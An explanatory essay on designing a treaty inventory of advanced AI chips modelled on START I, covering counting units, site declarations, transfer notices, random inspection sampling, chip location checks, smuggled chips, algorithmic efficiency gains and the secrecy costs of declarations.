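A chip inventory could borrow most of START I's record-keeping: dated lists by site, serial numbers, notices of changes and a rule for converting different models into a common unit. Satellites can't count chips as they can silos, so the treaty's easiest check would not be available, and much of the checking would have to rely on inspectors and manufacturers' records.

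Several researchers have proposed inventories of this kind. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical agreement under which each state would declare to an international organization the locations, specifications and unique identifiers of its most advanced AI chips, as well as the machines that make them. The agreement would allow data-center chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit for a limited time. The aim is to catch "many" chips at undeclared locations, so the system would tolerate a few missing ones.

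*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database that would track each chip from the factory onward, recording its serial number, past owners, declared use and transfers. Certified auditors would visit large data centers to check the entries. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, outline a simpler register that they think is feasible in less than a year. Governments would report their data centers and count the chips in them, sellers would record each change of owner, and inspectors would look for a random sample of the listed chips. They cite Shavit (2023) among earlier discussions of a register.

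Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings, because only a few factories make the chips, while hidden sites are hard to find and owners may be able to train one model across several sites.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on AI far smarter than people. The United States and China would lead a coalition that locates existing chips, tracks new ones and monitors what they compute. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

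### From missiles to chips

| START I element | What it could become for chips | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of weapon | Chips by model, and by whether they are installed, stored, in transit or awaiting destruction | No clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips |
| Counting rules | A fixed rating for each model, in H100-equivalents | A rating based on speed ignores memory |
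| Site lists and diagrams | Every data center above a set size, with the halls that hold AI servers | Small sites are numerous and easy to set up |
| Unique identifiers | A serial number on each server and a secret key in each chip | Owners can swap labels, and someone might copy a key |
| Change notices | Reports of moves, sales and destruction | There could be a million changes a year |
| New-site notices | One notice when construction starts and another before chips arrive | Converting an old building needs little visible construction |
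| Restricted access | Full lists for governments, and totals for the public | Companies want to keep some details from governments too |

Negotiators would first have to decide what to count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes between the chip, the circuit board that carries it, the server that encloses several boards, and the cluster of connected servers. Servers are probably the most practical unit for inspectors, who can count them without opening them. They would be the equivalent of launchers in the missile treaties.

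START I had a rule for sealed containers that would suit servers. Under the treaty text from the US State Department, a launch canister counted as holding a missile from the time it left the factory that loaded it until the missile was launched or removed for destruction. Canisters for different types of missile also had to look different. A chip treaty could count every server as full from the day it left the factory and require a distinct case for each model. The counting rule would overstate the number of working chips, but owners could not lower their totals by claiming that some servers were empty.

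The rule would not stop an owner from removing chips from a declared server and using them elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest using tamper-evident seals and monitoring the chips with cameras.

Scher and colleagues define the common unit, one H100-equivalent, as 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. They acknowledge that memory matters too, but consider speed more important. Their draft doesn't need an exact definition of an AI chip, because it would count any group of chips that could train or run AI models and whose combined speed exceeded the limit. Machines in different buildings would count as one group if the connection between them was fast enough.

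The limit of 16 follows from the draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s working at half their rated speed would perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second:

10^24 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years.

Someone could still break the ban with a small hidden cluster, but it would take too long to be worthwhile.

Another START I practice could help the parties agree on ratings. Before the treaty took effect, each side exhibited its missiles and bombers so that the other could check the declared technical data by observation and measurement, according to commentary from the Federation of American Scientists. A manufacturer could exhibit one server of each model and run an agreed speed test, after which inspectors would only need to recognize the model.

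### A sample entry and a transfer

Suppose a government declares a data center called Northfield. It holds H100s and a newer chip, which the parties have agreed to rate at 2.5 H100-equivalents.

| Item | Declared on January 1 | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Location and boundary | Coordinates and a site diagram | Satellite images |
| Owner, operator and main renters | Three company names | Sales records and contracts |
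| H100s installed | 24,000 in 3,000 servers | Inspectors count servers and read a sample of serial numbers |
| Newer chips installed | 8,000 in 1,000 servers | The same |
| H100s in storage | 400 in 50 servers | Inspectors visit the storeroom |
| Total capacity | 44,400 H100-equivalents | Arithmetic: 24,000 + (8,000 × 2.5) + 400 |
| Power for computing equipment | 56 megawatts | Cooling equipment in satellite images |

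An estimate from imagery accurate to within a factor of 1.4 would fall between 40 and 78 megawatts. It could reveal a very large error in the entry, but it could not be used to check the 400 stored chips, which use no power.

On March 3 the owner sends 200 servers containing 1,600 H100s to a second declared site, Southgate, which already has 10,000. They arrive on March 7. Under START I's deadlines, the owner would report the reduction at Northfield by March 8, the completed journey and the serial numbers by March 9, and the addition at Southgate by March 12. The July update should show 22,400 installed H100s at Northfield and 11,600 at Southgate, for an unchanged total of 34,000. If Northfield still listed 24,000, the owner would have either counted some chips twice or acquired 1,600 more without reporting them.

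The numbers would also balance if the owner had sent empty servers and kept the chips. Inspectors at Southgate would have to open some of the cases, or test the chips electronically.

An electronic test could use a secret key stored inside the chip. The chip would respond to a query in a way that requires the key, so a copied label would not be enough to pass. Trusted servers could also time the responses to estimate where the chip is. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. That could rule out a distant country but could not identify a building.

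H100s already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt it is secure against a capable government. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. They estimate that secure location checks are at least two years away, although a separate tamper-proof processor attached to existing chips might be ready sooner.

*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that new chips work only if they securely confirm their location. The inventory would then depend less on honest reporting by owners, but a fault in the checking system could shut down legitimate data centers.

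### How many notices?

START I's five-day rule would be hard to apply to individual chips. If one in 20 of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips moved, changed owner or failed each year, owners would have to report about a million changes, compared with about 2,150 notifications a year under New START.

Owners could report whole shipments instead, and the treaty could exempt moves of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer. An owner could then send away 1,600 chips in 100 small batches without reporting any of them. A complete update every six months would reveal the loss, but by then the chips could have been running elsewhere for months.

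New sites would need two notices, because construction and chip installation can be many months apart. The government could report a site when workers break ground, which satellites can confirm, and report the chips before they arrive. Defining a visible stage at which a site begins to count, as START I did for silos, would also help. That stage could be the installation of cooling equipment.

### What companies and governments already disclose

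Nobody publishes anything close to the Northfield entry. Existing and proposed disclosures cover parts of it, for different readers.

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would add checks on where exported chips end up. The checks could be inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

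*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version of the bill whose methods include "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved location. The Commerce Department would choose among the methods and would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrive. START I reduced this problem by having inspectors name a site only after they had entered the country.

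The bill covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not produce an inventory of American data centers. Its information would go to American regulators, with no matching list for China. The bill might still become law soon. Lawmakers are considering adding it to the annual defense bill, and on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for a group of chip restrictions, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

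Some figures on company spending are public. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. This sum is hard to convert into a number of chips. If all of it had gone on renting H100s, it would have paid for about 2.3 million running continuously through the quarter at $2 an hour, or half as many at $4 an hour.

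Anthropic has also begun to publish how it divides its computing power among activities. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. But these shares do not show how much computing power a company has in total. A company that doubled its number of chips while cutting the share it uses to develop new models from 60 percent to 40 percent would be using a third more chips for development than before.

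Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a fuller account, in which each company would log every job it runs, with the chip type and number of hours, and publish a summary for auditors to check. They do not think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, but estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. These logs would complement a chip inventory by showing how a company used the chips it declared.

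### Chips sold before the register

The oldest entries would be the hardest to complete. Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. That is about 2 percent of the 20.2 million, so a register that listed 98 percent of all chips could still miss enough of them to build such a supercomputer.

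Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips there are, whatever their share of the total. They therefore reject the reply that new chips will soon outnumber the old ones. Suppose a million of 20 million chips are missing from the register. If the world total grows to 80 million, the missing share falls from 5 percent to a little over 1 percent, but the owners of the missing chips can still do as much with them.

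They also think a voluntary register would fail because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Their draft therefore combines mandatory reports with supply records, intelligence, checks on power use, inspections and whistleblowers.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a register especially useful against training spread over many sites, since such training is less efficient and needs more chips. But newer methods let different kinds of hardware work together, so a company could declare enough chips for a permitted training run and secretly add older, unregistered ones to exceed the limit.

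The prospects are much better for new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a register as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide made chips at process nodes below 14 nanometers in 2023. Monitors could count chips as they leave these facilities, as American monitors counted missiles leaving Votkinsk, but they too would miss anything that left before monitoring began.

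Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its disputed status could keep it from signing the treaty. Scher and colleagues point to its nuclear facilities as a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects them under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Manufacturers' sales records could help with older chips. If a manufacturer shipped 50,000 chips to a company that declared only 42,000, inspectors could ask where the other 8,000 went. The company might have sold, scrapped or lost them, or might be hiding them. Each resale makes the chips harder to trace, especially if a smuggler set up one of the buyers to conceal the real destination.

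The sheer number of chips is less of a problem for inspectors than it seems. Suppose 1 percent of the chips on a large site's list are missing, and inspectors look for 300 entries chosen at random. The chance that they find at least one missing chip is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95, or 95 percent.

The sample can be the same size for a million chips as for 24,000. But 1 percent of 24,000 is 240 chips, while 1 percent of a million is 10,000, so with the same sample size, larger losses could go undetected at larger sites. Inspectors would also need to choose the 300 chips from different servers, since an owner would probably remove whole servers at a time. The sample would not cover undeclared sites.

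### Private owners and foreign renters

The governments that signed START I owned the missiles it covered. Private companies own many AI chips, so each government would need domestic laws requiring them to report their chips, and it might still be unsure whether its declaration was complete. A false entry could come from a company that had deceived its own government, which would make it harder to assign blame, but the other party would face the same hidden chips whoever was responsible.

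Renting creates a further difficulty because a company in one country can own chips in a second and rent them over the internet to a developer in a third. The 2023 proposal for chip accounting makes each state responsible for the chips in its territory, which is the simplest rule for inspectors. But a country that rented all its computing power from abroad could then truthfully declare no chips. The register would therefore have to record the main users as well as the owner and location.

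*The Closing Window* recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent chips in large data centers instead. Inspectors would then have fewer places to visit, but small companies would depend on the large ones that own the data centers.

### Does a chip count stay meaningful as algorithms improve?

Unlike missile launchers, AI chips in effect become more powerful as software improves, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 370 in three years, and in a little under six years it would fit within their limit of 16 H100s. They therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms too, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

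Anthropic's recent disclosures add to the concern. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year took no more than 10^26 operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure and that many recent improvements had come from algorithms. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic now favors lowering the threshold for regulating large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 operations.

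As the threshold falls, analysts would have to rely less on satellite images and more on the register. If each H100 works at half its rated speed for 90 days, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 26,000 of them, and a run of 10^25 needs about 2,600. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, the larger cluster would draw about 26 megawatts, and satellites would have a good chance of finding it. The smaller cluster would draw about 2.6 megawatts, similar to the data centers that Clymer's search program missed.

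*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had referred only to "most" models, so its strongest ones might have used more computation. He thought the outcome depended on how much computation the more dangerous abilities require, which the disclosure does not show.

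There is also a good case that the total number of chips will remain informative even if the size of a single training run does not. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model to show how much:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

In this model, ten times as much research labor, including work by AI, makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if the number of chips stays the same. Cutting the chips to a tenth with the same labor slows progress to about 35 percent of its former rate. The exponents are uncertain, but a limit on chips would slow the search for better algorithms as long as experiments need substantial computing power. McCandlish likewise said that computing resources remain important to AI research.

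The treaty could keep the inventory separate from the limits that depend on it. The inventory would record models, serial numbers and speeds, which do not change when algorithms improve. The parties would revise the permitted totals instead. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days if delay posed a security risk. The United States and China could each veto keeping the change.

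Kaplan discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Companies could agree not to pass a certain level until they understood their models better. Such a limit would account for better algorithms but not for the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Outsiders would also need access to a company's models to check the figure, whereas they can count chips without seeing the models.

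### What would a declaration give away?

Companies have commercial reasons to keep much of this information secret. When the research group METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could help other developers. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the training figures also had a competitive downside, but thought the subject had become too important to keep them secret.

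A chip count is probably less sensitive than the results of experiments. A competitor could still use it to tell when a company was preparing for a large training run, especially if the register recorded deliveries within five days. Delaying wider release of the data would help, as it did for START I's movement reports. Companies would have more reason to resist if inspectors could see what the chips were computing, but for a simple inventory, inspectors could read serial numbers with the screens off and the data connections out of reach.

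Military secrecy may be harder to accommodate. A government might run intelligence or weapons programs on some of the declared chips, and a list of models and quantities would show roughly how much computing power it had for them. But if it could exempt military sites, it could hide chips there. START I had no such conflict because the weapons it counted were all military.

A site list could also help an attacker. The added danger is probably small for large campuses, because their coordinates are easy to find in commercial images. Rounding the coordinates to the nearest minute, as START I did, would therefore give little protection. The list would reveal more about small sites and storerooms, and about which of several similar buildings held the most valuable chips. Diagrams of entrances, power supplies and cooling equipment could help saboteurs, so governments would have good reason to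 keep those diagrams confidential.

The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes this risk more serious because it would let members use other means to disrupt a dangerous project if diplomacy and sanctions failed to stop it. A government that expected to be accused might therefore see its own declaration as a list of targets.

Electronic location checks could reduce the exposure, since Scher and Thiergart think such checks could reveal only a chip's general location. But inspectors would still need an address to confirm that the answers came from the chip and not from a device with a copy of its key. A single break-in at a central database could also expose every declared site. The two sides in START I sent lists directly to each other. Parties to a chip treaty could do the same, with the international body holding only totals and the record of unresolved questions.
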